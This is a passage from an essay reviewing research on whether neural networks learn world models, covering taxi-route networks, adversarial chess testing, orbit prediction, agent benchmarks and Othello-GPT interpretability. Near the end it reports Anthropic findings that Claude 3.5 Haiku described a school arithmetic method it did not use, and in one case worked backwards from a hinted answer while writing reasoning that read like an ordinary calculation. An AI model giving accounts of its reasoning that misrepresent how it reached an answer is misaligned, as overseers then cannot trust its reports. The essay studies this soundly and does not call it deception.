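where $q(s)$ is the state that history $s$ leads to and $L(s)$ is the set of all its legal continuations, however long. It holds in any world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, provided that we don't count two states as different when nothing that happens later could reveal the difference. Mathematicians know it as part of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s.

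Vafa and colleagues turn the rule into two measures. Compression measures how often a model allows the same continuations after two histories that reach the same state. Distinction measures how well it captures the real differences between two states. A tester needs both, because a system that allowed every continuation would score perfectly on compression and zero on distinction.

A network gives every continuation some probability, so testers must decide which ones count as allowed. Vafa and colleagues mainly used a cutoff of 1% for each step. This cutoff makes compression a harsh measure. If a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another that ends in the same place, the pair scores zero even though the network treats the two histories almost identically.

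### Taxis in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used a map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them, as a full-sized version of the street. They trained networks from scratch on sequences that gave only a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi trips. Another learned from the shortest routes after the researchers randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks.

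All three networks were excellent by ordinary standards. The next turn they ranked as most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new trips. Of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes, 97% were the shortest possible. A linear probe identified the taxi's current intersection from the activations at least 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then forced the network to take detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced its choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a route to the destination.

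| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of a detour per turn | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 66% | 6% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 64% | 4% |
| Random wanderings | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged roughly 40 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of trips would have met at least one. The share of valid routes also fell by about a third, so a single detour seems to have been enough to ruin most trips. Detours in random legal directions did nearly as much damage, reducing valid routes to 69%. The network had learned much more than Anna's list of routes, since it could find the shortest way between places it had never seen paired, but like Anna at a closed bridge, it often failed when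 forced off its route.

The low distinction scores are partly an effect of the training. A network trained only on efficient routes can be expected to give a legal turn in the wrong direction a probability below 1%, and its score would be the same if it had not learned that the street existed. The low compression scores are harder to explain this way, because the best route from a corner to a given destination doesn't depend on how the taxi got to that corner.

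The third network also had about 40 times as much training text as the first and many more parameters, so some of its advantage could come from scale. But the second network was as large as the third and had about 14 times as much text as the first, and it was no better than the first at detours. Training on taxis in odd places therefore probably mattered more than scale.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Even for the network trained on random wanderings, the map included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, they recovered a map much closer to the real one, so the network's errors can't have been random slips. But the network's map makes the practical problem look worse than it is, because the same network still produced valid routes on 93%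 of trips when half of its turns were at risk of being overridden.

### Playing chess to provoke an illegal reply

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the cutoff by looking only at the move a network actually chooses. They ask whether the network is sound, which means that it never continues a valid sequence with an invalid step. If $W(s)$ is the set of legal moves after a sequence $s$ and $m(s)$ is the network's choice, then soundness requires

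$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every valid sequence after which a legal move exists. A sound network doesn't have to be capable of playing every legal game. Theoretical work has shown that no method can guarantee learning both properties from examples alone, whereas soundness is possible in principle.

A single illegal reply disproves soundness, but there are far too many chess games to search them all. Balogh and Jelasity therefore wrote an adversary that plays White against the network. It makes only legal moves, and it chooses them to provoke an illegal reply. After a sequence $s$, it plays

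$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

where $M(b \mid sa)$ is the probability the network gives to reply $b$ after White plays $a$. In practice, the adversary tries each of its legal moves and looks up the network's most probable illegal reply to each. If that reply has a probability of 2% after a knight move and 30% after a pawn move, it moves the pawn. Every game is an adversarial question in the full sense, built with access to the network's own probabilities.

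Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks of 86 million parameters each on written lists of moves, using six collections of games and four training methods. The ordinary method rewards a network for predicting the move that somebody played. The second rewards it for giving equal probability to every legal move. The other two add a component that outputs the positions of the pieces.

In ordinary games, the 12 networks trained on the three largest collections chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. The attack figures below come from 1,000 games per network, each starting from a different ten-move opening in that network's training data. The version of the adversary used in these games adds up the probabilities of all the illegal replies it considers, instead of using only the largest.

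| Training games | Legal moves, ordinary training | Attack success | Legal moves, trained on all legal options | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| 8 million by the chess program Stockfish | 99.8% | 64.4% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
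| 16 million by people on the website Lichess | 99.9% | 48.1% | 100.0% | 95.1% |

None of the 24 networks was sound. The attack succeeded in between 42% and 100% of games, depending on the network, and in more than 90% of games against 20 of them. The 12 networks with the extra component did about as well as their counterparts.

These figures don't measure how often a network fails in normal use, for the same reason that a test made of a model's past failures doesn't. The Lichess network with ordinary training chose legal moves 99.85% of the time. It would make about 35 replies in a game of average length, so about 5% of games would contain an illegal move if its errors were spread evenly. Against an opponent who moved at random, it failed in 11% of games.

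The result for the network at the bottom right of the table needs a different explanation. That network had the best record in ordinary games, 99.98%, yet the attack beat it 95% of the time. It also failed in 91% of games against random moves, after about 142 moves on average. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and Balogh and Jelasity found that many of the networks suddenly became unreliable beyond that length.

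They take this as a sign that the networks lack an abstract representation of the board that doesn't depend on how long the game has lasted. But the cause could simply be that networks of this design learn a separate code for each place in a sequence, and training never adjusted the codes for places it didn't reach. When Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with a newer design, some networks could still choose legal moves after move 150. But these were even easier to beat overall, so the length limit isn't the main reason that networks are unsound.

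An attack could also succeed by getting a network to declare a game over too early. With the original version of the adversary, this accounted for about half of the successes against the network trained on 10 million random games. Two of the most common kinds of illegal move were moving a piece that could not move, for instance because the player had to respond to a check, and making a move such as jumping over another piece.

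### Sixty random moves

The Lichess network with ordinary training looks fairly robust at 48%. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it did well by steering games towards familiar positions. It had learned which moves people tend to play, so it mostly chose from a few sensible ones. They tested this by starting the games with random legal moves.

The original adversary beat this network in about 39% of games from ordinary openings. It succeeded in 67% after 20 random moves, 79% after 40, and 86% after 60. The rules of chess are the same in random positions as in ordinary ones, so a network that had learned them should not have become so much worse. The comparison isn't exact, because even the shortest random openings seem to have been twice as long as the ordinary ones. But the rise from 67% to 86% with more random moves supports the same conclusion.

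The result complicates the lesson from the taxis, where training on random routes worked best by far. The network trained on 10 million random games had seen strange positions throughout training, yet the same adversary beat it in 97% of games from openings of the kind it had trained on. The Lichess network did better than that even after 60 random moves, perhaps partly because it had more training games. A network that plays purposefully may also give an adversary fewer illegal replies to exploit.

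### A board that hardly affects the moves

Balogh and Jelasity also used linear probes to read the position of every piece from each network's final layer. On the Lichess network with ordinary training, the probe was correct on 97% of squares. This overstates its accuracy a little, since empty squares are easy, but it was also correct on 92% of the squares where there was a piece or the probe predicted one. By the standards of many probing studies, this would count as good evidence of a world model.

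If the network used this board to choose its moves, corrupting the board should cause illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity built another adversary that chose whichever legal move most increased the probe's errors. It made the probe less accurate, but it provoked an illegal reply from the Lichess network in only about 6% of games, less often than random moves did. About four in five of those illegal replies were also illegal on the probe's board, so the network chose them even though the information needed to reject them was present.

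Training a network to report the board didn't help much either. The Lichess network trained this way reported almost every square correctly, but the stronger attack still succeeded against it in 42% of games, compared with 48% for the network without this training. Balogh and Jelasity also calculated which changes to the final layer would most improve the board report and which would most improve the move. The two directions of change were almost at right angles, so improving either the report or the move would hardly affect the other.

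This is good evidence that the board in the final layer has little effect on the moves, but weaker evidence that the network never uses a board. A representation in an earlier layer could shape the moves and also leave a trace that the probe detects in the final layer. To find out, researchers have to edit the earlier layers, as they have done with Othello-GPT, a network trained on a different board game.

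### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he knew that they move in ellipses, but he couldn't explain why their orbits had that shape. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to problems that didn't involve planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that has learned to predict orbits is more like Kepler or Newton.

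They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. It did so almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the network had Newton's picture inside it, a few examples of forces should have been enough for it to work out the rest. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. For comparison, they gave a very simple method the same 1%, along with the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the forces well.

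They then trained the network on forces from thousands of solar systems and used software to find the formula that best matched its predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. The network had apparently learned to predict forces locally without learning a single law of gravity.

A heavy planet follows almost exactly the same path around its sun as a light one, so its path reveals next to nothing about its mass. Because the force depends on that mass, a physicist might object that the force can't be worked out from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues deal with this reasonably well. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet to remove the effect of its mass. In the search for a formula, they gave the network two of the true forces from every system in the test.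 They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses, but the formula they recovered from it, $m_1/e^r$, was wrong as well.

It is less clear how much of the failure comes from the extra training. The simple comparison method received the right quantities directly, so its result shows that 1% of the forces is enough data, but not that a network of this kind would have learned well from it. Another study recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits using a different kind of network, with Newton's laws of motion built in. It was still unclear in early 2026 why the force law didn't emerge in the ordinary network, and *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) made this its central question.

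The result also doesn't show that the network had no world model. Kepler had a good model of planetary motion without knowing the force law either. As Vafa and colleagues acknowledge, their method can only test for a specified world model, so it can reject Newton's without identifying what the network uses instead.

They got a clue from simpler worlds, including a line of positions very like the street with five corners. Every network they tried on this line always chose a legal next step. They then trained each network on small new tasks where the right answer depended only on the walker's position. On a scale from 0 to 1, a transformer, the design behind today's language models, scored 0.48 for giving the same answer to histories that ended in the same place, while an older design called an LSTM scored 0.78. In Othello, networks trained to output the board often produced a wrong one that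 had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This is like confusing corners 3 and 4 of the street, which have the same legal next turns. Training a network to predict the next move only indirectly trains it to tell such positions apart.

### What small networks can say about large ones

All these networks had at most 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's, and each was trained on one kind of sequence, without a written statement of the rules. A general language model's training data probably states the rules of chess and Newton's law thousands of times, and the model can write out its working or write a program that applies the rules. We therefore can't assume that it makes illegal moves as often as a small network trained on game records.

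The small networks refute the general argument that a system which predicts a world almost perfectly must have learned how that world works. If that inference fails for taxis and planets, researchers can't assume it holds for language models. But they have to test a given language model to find out whether it has learned the rules of a given world.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested language models with puzzles about seating three people in three seats. Each statement, such as "a certain person is in seat 1", rules out some of the six possible arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements left only one possible arrangement. When two different sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it should have accepted the same further statements after both, but it scored only 0.21 on this test, called the compression score. The best of the eight models, a version of Qwen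 1.5, scored 0.53. This weakness is surprising because six arrangements are few enough to write down. But the measure is strict, the models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues did not test people for comparison.

### Exploring without a goal

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, a test for worlds that a model has to discover for itself. The paper applies it to 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of things such as growing plants. The player first explores a world with no goal or score, and can reset it at any time. The player is then given a task, which may be to fill in a hidden part of the scene, to notice when one of the rules changes, or to bring about a particular arrangement. With three tasks per world, there are 129 problems.

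People outscored all five models in every world and on every kind of task. The models were Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, o3 and a reasoning version of Qwen3, all from 2025. Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people and collected 20 attempts at each problem. They took the score at the 80th percentile as the human result, because many participants did not seem to be trying. On a problem scored as right or wrong, this gives people full marks even if only five of the 20 succeeded, whereas a model that solved a quarter of such problems, with one attempt at each, would score 25%. The method therefore exaggerates the human lead, and it would have helped to report the average human score as well.

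The differences in how people and models explored depend less on this choice. People reset every world at least once, while Claude never reset 31 of the 43. People also tended to repeat much of what they had done before a reset, with an average overlap of 0.64, compared with 0.19 to 0.36 for the models. Repeating an action from the same starting point is a sensible way to find out what causes what. Warrier and colleagues think this helps explain the gap in scores, but say an experiment would be needed to establish it.

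The models' written working suggested that they sometimes recognised that what they saw in the task contradicted the rules they had inferred while exploring, but answered according to those rules anyway. This resembles the car wash answers that mentioned the car and still recommended walking.

Models have changed a great deal since then. Given GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which also uses unfamiliar interactive worlds, the gap in WorldTest may no longer exist.

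### Keeping a world running

More recent models still have trouble managing a whole world rather than acting in it. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested three models on 37 cases and five other models on some of them. In 31 of the cases, the model receives a story in instalments and must use software tools to make its events happen in a simulated world. If a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard then opens the gate with it, the model has to make the courier give the guard the card, even if the story doesn't mention the handover.

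A judge model decided which events had taken place, and a program then checked whether they had happened in the right order and for the right reasons. On the nine cases that all eight models took, the models completed 69% to 81% of the required items but satisfied only 51% to 74% of the relations between events. They did worst on cause and effect. They met 68% of the causal requirements on average when the whole world was set up in advance, but 36% when they had only a map and had to build everything else.

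In the other six cases, the model predicts how the world will change, and a program rather than a judge compares every predicted value with what actually happens. The score, called F1, combines the share of predicted changes that were correct with the share of actual changes that the model predicted. The models scored between 0.24 and 0.72 when they knew the rules in detail but got no feedback, and between 0.03 and 0.15 when they had only rough descriptions of the rules.

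Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude from this drop that models depend on the text of the rules and have not genuinely mastered the world's dynamics. That seems unfair, because nobody can predict a tank's exact level from a description that leaves out how fast it fills, however well they understand tanks. The models were much better at identifying which rules would take effect, scoring 0.28 to 0.50, which suggests that missing numbers explain much of the drop.

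Performance with the full rules is more informative. The average score fell from 0.68 for the earliest predictions to 0.44 for the latest, as expected if errors build up. In a separate test, no model scored above 0.23 when predicting the state of the world 48 time units ahead. These results show limits on using such models as simulators. However, the eight models did not include GPT-6 Astra or any version of Claude, and the main results include no human scores to show how hard the predictions are.

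Chen, Zhang and colleagues also ran one model in a second harness, and its scores hardly changed. They infer that the results reflect the models rather than the software around them. Testing one model in one other harness is weak evidence for this, given how much the harness mattered for ARC-AGI-3.

### Is soundness too much to ask?

A network that plays a million legal games and then makes one illegal move does not meet the definition of soundness. Almost anyone who has played much chess also fails to meet it, since even strong players sometimes overlook a check when they are short of time. Nobody concludes that these players don't know how the pieces move, so being unsound is compatible with knowing the rules in the ordinary sense.

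The networks also played a harder version of the game than most people do. They received only a list of moves, as in blindfold play, and their opponent could look up how they would respond before choosing its move. Balogh and Jelasity tested no people, so we can't say whether a 99.85% rate of legal moves is good or bad for a player who can't see the board, though an amateur might well do worse.

The networks cannot reconsider a move, and this does count against them. A network that always picks its most probable move will repeat the same illegal move every time the same game is played, while a person who knows the rules will usually see the mistake when someone points it out. A general language model can reconsider, so a fairer comparison would tell both a blindfold player and a language model that their last move was illegal and let them try again. Mistakes they could correct would look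 like slips, while mistakes they repeated in other positions would suggest that they were missing a rule.

How strict the standard should be depends on the claim. The claim that a network has recovered the rules of chess implies that it gets every position right, so one counterexample refutes it. The weaker claim that the network contains a partial world model, which Li and colleagues expect of most networks, doesn't require soundness, so anyone making it needs to know how often and where the network fails. The Lichess network with ordinary training is estimated to fail in about 5% of ordinary games, 11% of games against random moves, and 48% of games against the stronger attack.

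## Can evidence from inside the model settle what its answers leave open?

Two short programs might use different rules to decide whether a year is a leap year. One checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The other follows the full calendar rule, which also requires century years to be divisible by 400. They agree on all 199 years from 1901 to 2099, because the only century year in that range is 2000, which passes both tests. Nobody could tell them apart by asking about those years, but anyone who read the code would see that the first is wrong about 2100.

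Researchers who look inside a language model also want to know which of several possible methods produces its answers, and therefore where those answers will go wrong. But a network has no readable code, only a very large set of numbers, which are easy to misinterpret. A linear probe could read almost the whole board from the final layer of one of the chess networks, but what it read had little effect on the network's moves. Researchers have gone further with Othello-GPT, a small network trained on a simpler game, and edited its internal representation of the board.

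### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, with four squares filled at the start. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows directly which squares are occupied, but you have to replay the game to find out what colour each disc is, and you need the colours to tell which moves are legal.

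Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for every square a player can fill. The training data did not include the rules, a picture of the board, or any indication that the tokens for neighbouring squares such as B4 and C4 were related. On new games, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

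It can't have done this by memorising games. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that started on C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and so about a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while a small two-layer network got only 1.7% wrong at its best layer. The more complex probe might have been working out the board by itself, so they also tried it on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, where it got roughly 26% wrong. Training had therefore put most of the information in the activations, though apparently not in a simple form.

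Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model represented the board in a simple form after all. Earlier probes had tested for black and white discs. Nanda and colleagues instead tested whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

| Probe | What it had to report | Squares correct at the best layer |
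|---|---|---|
| None (guess the most common state) | Black, white or empty | 61.8% |
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Two-layer network | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The change of labels makes such a difference because converting one set into the other isn't linear. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it doesn't, and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when $m \times t = 1$. Suppose a linear probe with access to only these two numbers calls a disc black when

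$$am + bt + k > 0$$

The probe must output "black" when $m$ and $t$ are both 1 and when both are −1. Adding those two conditions gives $2k > 0$. It must output "white" in the other two cases, and adding those conditions gives $2k < 0$. No value of $k$ satisfies both, so the probe must get at least one of the four cases wrong, even though its input contains the disc's ownership.

Someone who looked only at the probe results from 2022 might have concluded that Othello-GPT had no simple representation of the board. A failed probe, like a failed prompt, is inconclusive because a different one may succeed.

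### Changing the board but not the moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether the network used this board by editing it. They gave the network part of a game, chose a square, and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. The list of moves stayed the same. If the network used the board to predict moves, its predictions should be legal on the edited board.

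In one example, the researchers changed the model's representation of a disc at the fifth layer, but the next layer changed it back, presumably because it could still use unedited information about earlier moves. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer to make the change last.

If the edited board had, say, nine legal moves, they compared these with the network's nine most probable moves and counted every wrong inclusion and every omission as an error. Measured against the new board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each wrong inclusion pushes out a correct move, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that the predictions were perfect in at least 94% of the 1,000 cases.

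Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach. The average for these boards was 0.06, so at least 97% of the predictions were perfect. This is the study's most impressive result, because the network can't have learned which moves usually follow a position that never occurs.

Nanda and colleagues did the same with a much simpler edit. The linear probe gives a direction in the activations that corresponds to "mine" for each square, and they just added some of it:

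$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $x$ is the activations at one layer, $v$ is the direction, and $\alpha$ sets how far the activations move along it. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one left 0.02. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) also found that the linear board representation influences the network's moves, and that the strength of this effect depends on the layer and the size of the network.

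The network doesn't rely only on the board to predict moves, though. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the probe first got all 64 squares right with the layer where the list of legal moves was first correct. From about the middle of the game onwards, the list was sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be good enough. Editing the board still changed the predictions in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to combine both methods.

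### A rule for four squares

A person following a game would update the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because 60 updates in sequence would take about 60 layers and it has eight. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report by the forum user jylin04 and colleagues, investigated what it does instead.

One neuron, for example, responds when somebody has just played on A4 and the next two squares in the line, B4 and C4, are occupied. It then makes the network more likely to treat B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who has just moved. This is right if the new disc has trapped the discs on B4 and C4. But the neuron responds only to whether those squares are occupied, so it sometimes assigns discs to the wrong player, and the network takes a few more layers to correct the mistake. The rule applies only to these squares, and other neurons handle the same pattern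 elsewhere on the board.

The network chooses moves in a similar way. Othello has about a thousand arrangements of discs that can make a move legal, and jylin04 and colleagues found neurons in the later layers that detect most of them almost perfectly. Their best guess was that the network is a collection of independent rules of thumb, though they couldn't rule out that it also contains a single general method.

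In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used software to search for such rules. They tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth of the eight layers (layer 5, counting from 0), the trees explained at least 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

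They then switched off neurons to check whether the rules mattered. If a set of neurons recognises one diagonal that makes H3 legal, switching them off should reduce the probability of H3 when that diagonal makes it legal, but not when some other line does. For squares outside the central 16, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where it should have fallen and in 8% of the control positions.

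That is good evidence that the neurons do roughly what the rules describe. But in the other 66% of positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without the neurons that supposedly recognised it. Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms also contribute. They cite work on one of them, a set of circuits that carries changes of ownership from one move to the next and doesn't follow such rules.

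### Does a bag of rules count as a world model?

Othello-GPT has a world model by the criteria Li and colleagues set out in 2025, because the state of the board is easy to read from its activations and affects its moves. The criteria don't cover how the network works out the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg had all worked on the original Othello-GPT study, so it would be odd if their definition excluded it. But they also describe the network as using "a variety of brittle heuristics" alongside its representation of the board.

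*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical paper, uses Othello-GPT as an example of a system that has learned a hidden model of both the board and the rules. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) likewise takes training on Othello as evidence that language models can learn the rules of a complex system instead of memorising patterns.

The claim about the board is well supported, but the claim about the rules is harder to accept. Somebody who knows Othello applies one rule about trapping discs to any line, and a short program that did the same would make no errors. If Othello-GPT has to learn separately what happens around A4 and around every other square, it could handle most of the board perfectly and still get a rare arrangement in one corner wrong. This may explain its remaining errors, as jylin04 and colleagues suggest, although they hadn't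 checked.

One reply in the comments on their report is that this network could hardly have worked differently, because it has to check every square in a single pass, and even a general rule would need a separate copy for each place on the board. The circuits in a pocket calculator also add each column of digits separately, and nobody concludes from this that it lacks a general method of addition. But those circuits are identical copies of one correct design, whereas Othello-GPT's rules differ from place to place and some of them misfire.

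Vafa and colleagues found another sign that the board has a limited role. In their 2025 study, they also trained Othello networks on small new tasks, as they had with the line of positions, and scored them on giving the same answer to different games that had reached the same position. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 out of 1, and one without that earlier training scored 0.71, so learning to predict moves had not made the network any more likely to treat identical boards alike. These networks were newly trained and chose legal moves only about 90% of the time, so the original Othello-GPT might have done better.

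Othello-GPT seems to represent the state of the board and use that representation to choose moves. It doesn't seem to have a general grasp of the rules that change the board, or to use its representation readily for other purposes. Whether this counts as a "world model" matters less than the predictions it supports. If a system relies on many local rules, its failures should be scattered across cases that look unremarkable to a person, whereas one wrong general rule should cause failures everywhere it applies.

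### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters. GPT-3 had 7,000 times as many, and nobody knows in advance what in it would correspond to the Othello board. Even so, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced parts of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

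Researchers found that the model used two parallel routes to complete "36+59=". One estimated the answer's rough size, around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

This isn't the method that children learn at school, but it is a sound one. If $\hat{s}$ is the rough estimate and $s$ is the true sum, the combination gives the right answer whenever

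$$|\hat{s} - s| < 5$$

since no other number with the right last digit can then be closer to the estimate.

When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, offers a plausible reason. The model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but it had to learn to do sums by whatever method its training produced, and nothing in the training required the two to match.

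Testers often ask a model to explain itself, as Lacker did when he asked GPT-3 whether it understood his nonsense questions. The addition study shows that the reply is poor evidence of what happened inside the model, because the model can produce it without access to the earlier computation. The study doesn't show that the model was being deceptive or that it can't add, since a person who sees at once that 36 and 59 make 95 might also describe carrying the 1.

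Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is different, because the model computes the answer partly from that text. But this reasoning can also mislead. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model was given a hard calculation and a hint about the result. It worked backwards from the hinted result to find steps that led to it, but the text read like an ordinary calculation.

Knowing the method suggests which mistakes to look for. A system that combines a last digit with a rough size would tend to answer 73 or 93 to 31 + 52, which is 83, when its estimate is off by more than 5. Someone who adds column by column would be unlikely to make either mistake, because there is nothing to carry. The method might also explain GPT-4's errors in base 9, where 47 plus 35 is 83. A system that used its base-10 knowledge that 7 and 5 give a last digit of 2, along with a rough size of 80, would answer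 82. This is a guess, since Lindsey and colleagues studied a different model, but a tester could check it against GPT-4's wrong answers.

Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable and usually write out long reasoning before they answer, so they may do addition differently.

### Letters in a pond

A successful probe shows that a model contains some information, but leaves open whether the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates this with block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information for anything.

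The problem is worse in large networks because a probe has more numbers to work with. Othello-GPT's activations at each layer are a list of 512 numbers. A linear probe on them can fit almost any set of yes-or-no labels for 513 examples, including labels chosen by tossing a coin. Researchers guard against this by testing the probe on new examples, as Nanda and colleagues did with 1,000 games. Success on new examples shows that the information is in the activations, but later layers may not use it.

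Philosophers have therefore tried to say what else a representation needs. Millière and Buckner require that activations carry information about something, influence the system's behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be capable of being wrong. The edited boards in Othello-GPT meet all three requirements, since they describe the game falsely and the network still makes moves that fit them.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives a similar list and adds a point about failure. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets even when you use it to mop up milk, but it serves as a map only when you use it to find your way, even if you hold it upside down and reliably walk the wrong way. An accurate representation can therefore produce consistently wrong behaviour, depending on how the rest of the system uses it, and a tester who saw only that behaviour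 might conclude that the representation was absent.

### What an edit can break

Causal interventions are stronger evidence than probes, but they can mislead in two ways. An edit that has no effect doesn't prove that the network ignores the information, because later layers may restore what the edit changed. Othello-GPT sometimes restored a flipped disc at the next layer. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, describe the same problem in BERT, an older language model. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about grammar from its early layers, the later layers could often recover it.

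An edit that does have an effect may have worked by damaging the network. If you push the activations far enough in any direction, they reach values that never occur in normal use, and the output will probably change. A change in the answer is therefore weak evidence by itself. The evidence is much stronger if the answer changes in exactly the predicted way and everything else stays the same.

Davies and colleagues use this to measure competence. They edit a model's information about properties that should matter to a task and properties that shouldn't, then compare its answers with those of an ideal system under the same edits. To test whether a model can say what kind of thing an orangutan is, they would edit its information about categories, which should change the answer, and information such as whether the noun is plural, which shouldn't.

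Another precaution is to use activations that the network has produced itself. Millière and Buckner describe activation patching, in which researchers run a model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is" and replace the activations in one part of the network with those saved from the same part. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that part probably carries information about which country the prompt names. Each piece comes from a normal run, but the network might never produce the combination on its own.

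The Othello-GPT result holds up fairly well against this concern. The unreachable boards are abnormal by design, yet the network made exactly the moves that the rules of Othello would allow on them. Damage to the network would be very unlikely to produce that result.

### How much of a large model has anyone explained?

Three years after researchers began studying Othello-GPT, Singh and colleagues found short rules that gave a good description of just under half the neurons in one of its most orderly layers. Neurons in larger models are often harder to interpret, because one neuron can help represent many unrelated things.

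For large models, the method adds its own uncertainty. *Circuit Tracing*, which sets out the technique behind the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, explains that researchers trace the steps in a "replacement model", in which they have swapped hard-to-read parts of the original network for more readable ones trained to imitate them. The replacement and the original can produce the same output for different reasons, as the leap-year programs can, so researchers need to test any step they find in the replacement on the original. Lindsey and colleagues also report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and the model may do something messier on the rest.

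Internal evidence can show that a network has a representation much more easily than it can show that the network lacks one. If researchers find and test a world model in one layer, the network has that model, whatever its other layers do. To show that a large model has no representation of where a car needs to be, they would have to search the whole network for every possible format, including formats nobody has thought of yet.

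Internal evidence still depends partly on behaviour, because researchers judge their interpretations by what the network outputs. Nanda and colleagues, for example, know what their "mine" direction represents partly because adding it changes the network's moves. But no question could have obtained those outputs, because the network builds its board from whatever list of moves it is given. Researchers can only combine the moves of one game with the board of another by editing the network's internal state.

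### Breaking the tie

Othello-GPT may succeed because it works out the board and picks moves that are legal there, or because it relies on a huge number of correlations between moves without using a board. If it would choose a legal move 99.99% of the time under either explanation, another million correct moves wouldn't help us decide between them. The edits do distinguish them. If the network used only the list of moves, its choices should have stayed the same or become erratic. If it used a board, they should have changed to fit the new one, and in at least 94% of cases they did so perfectly.

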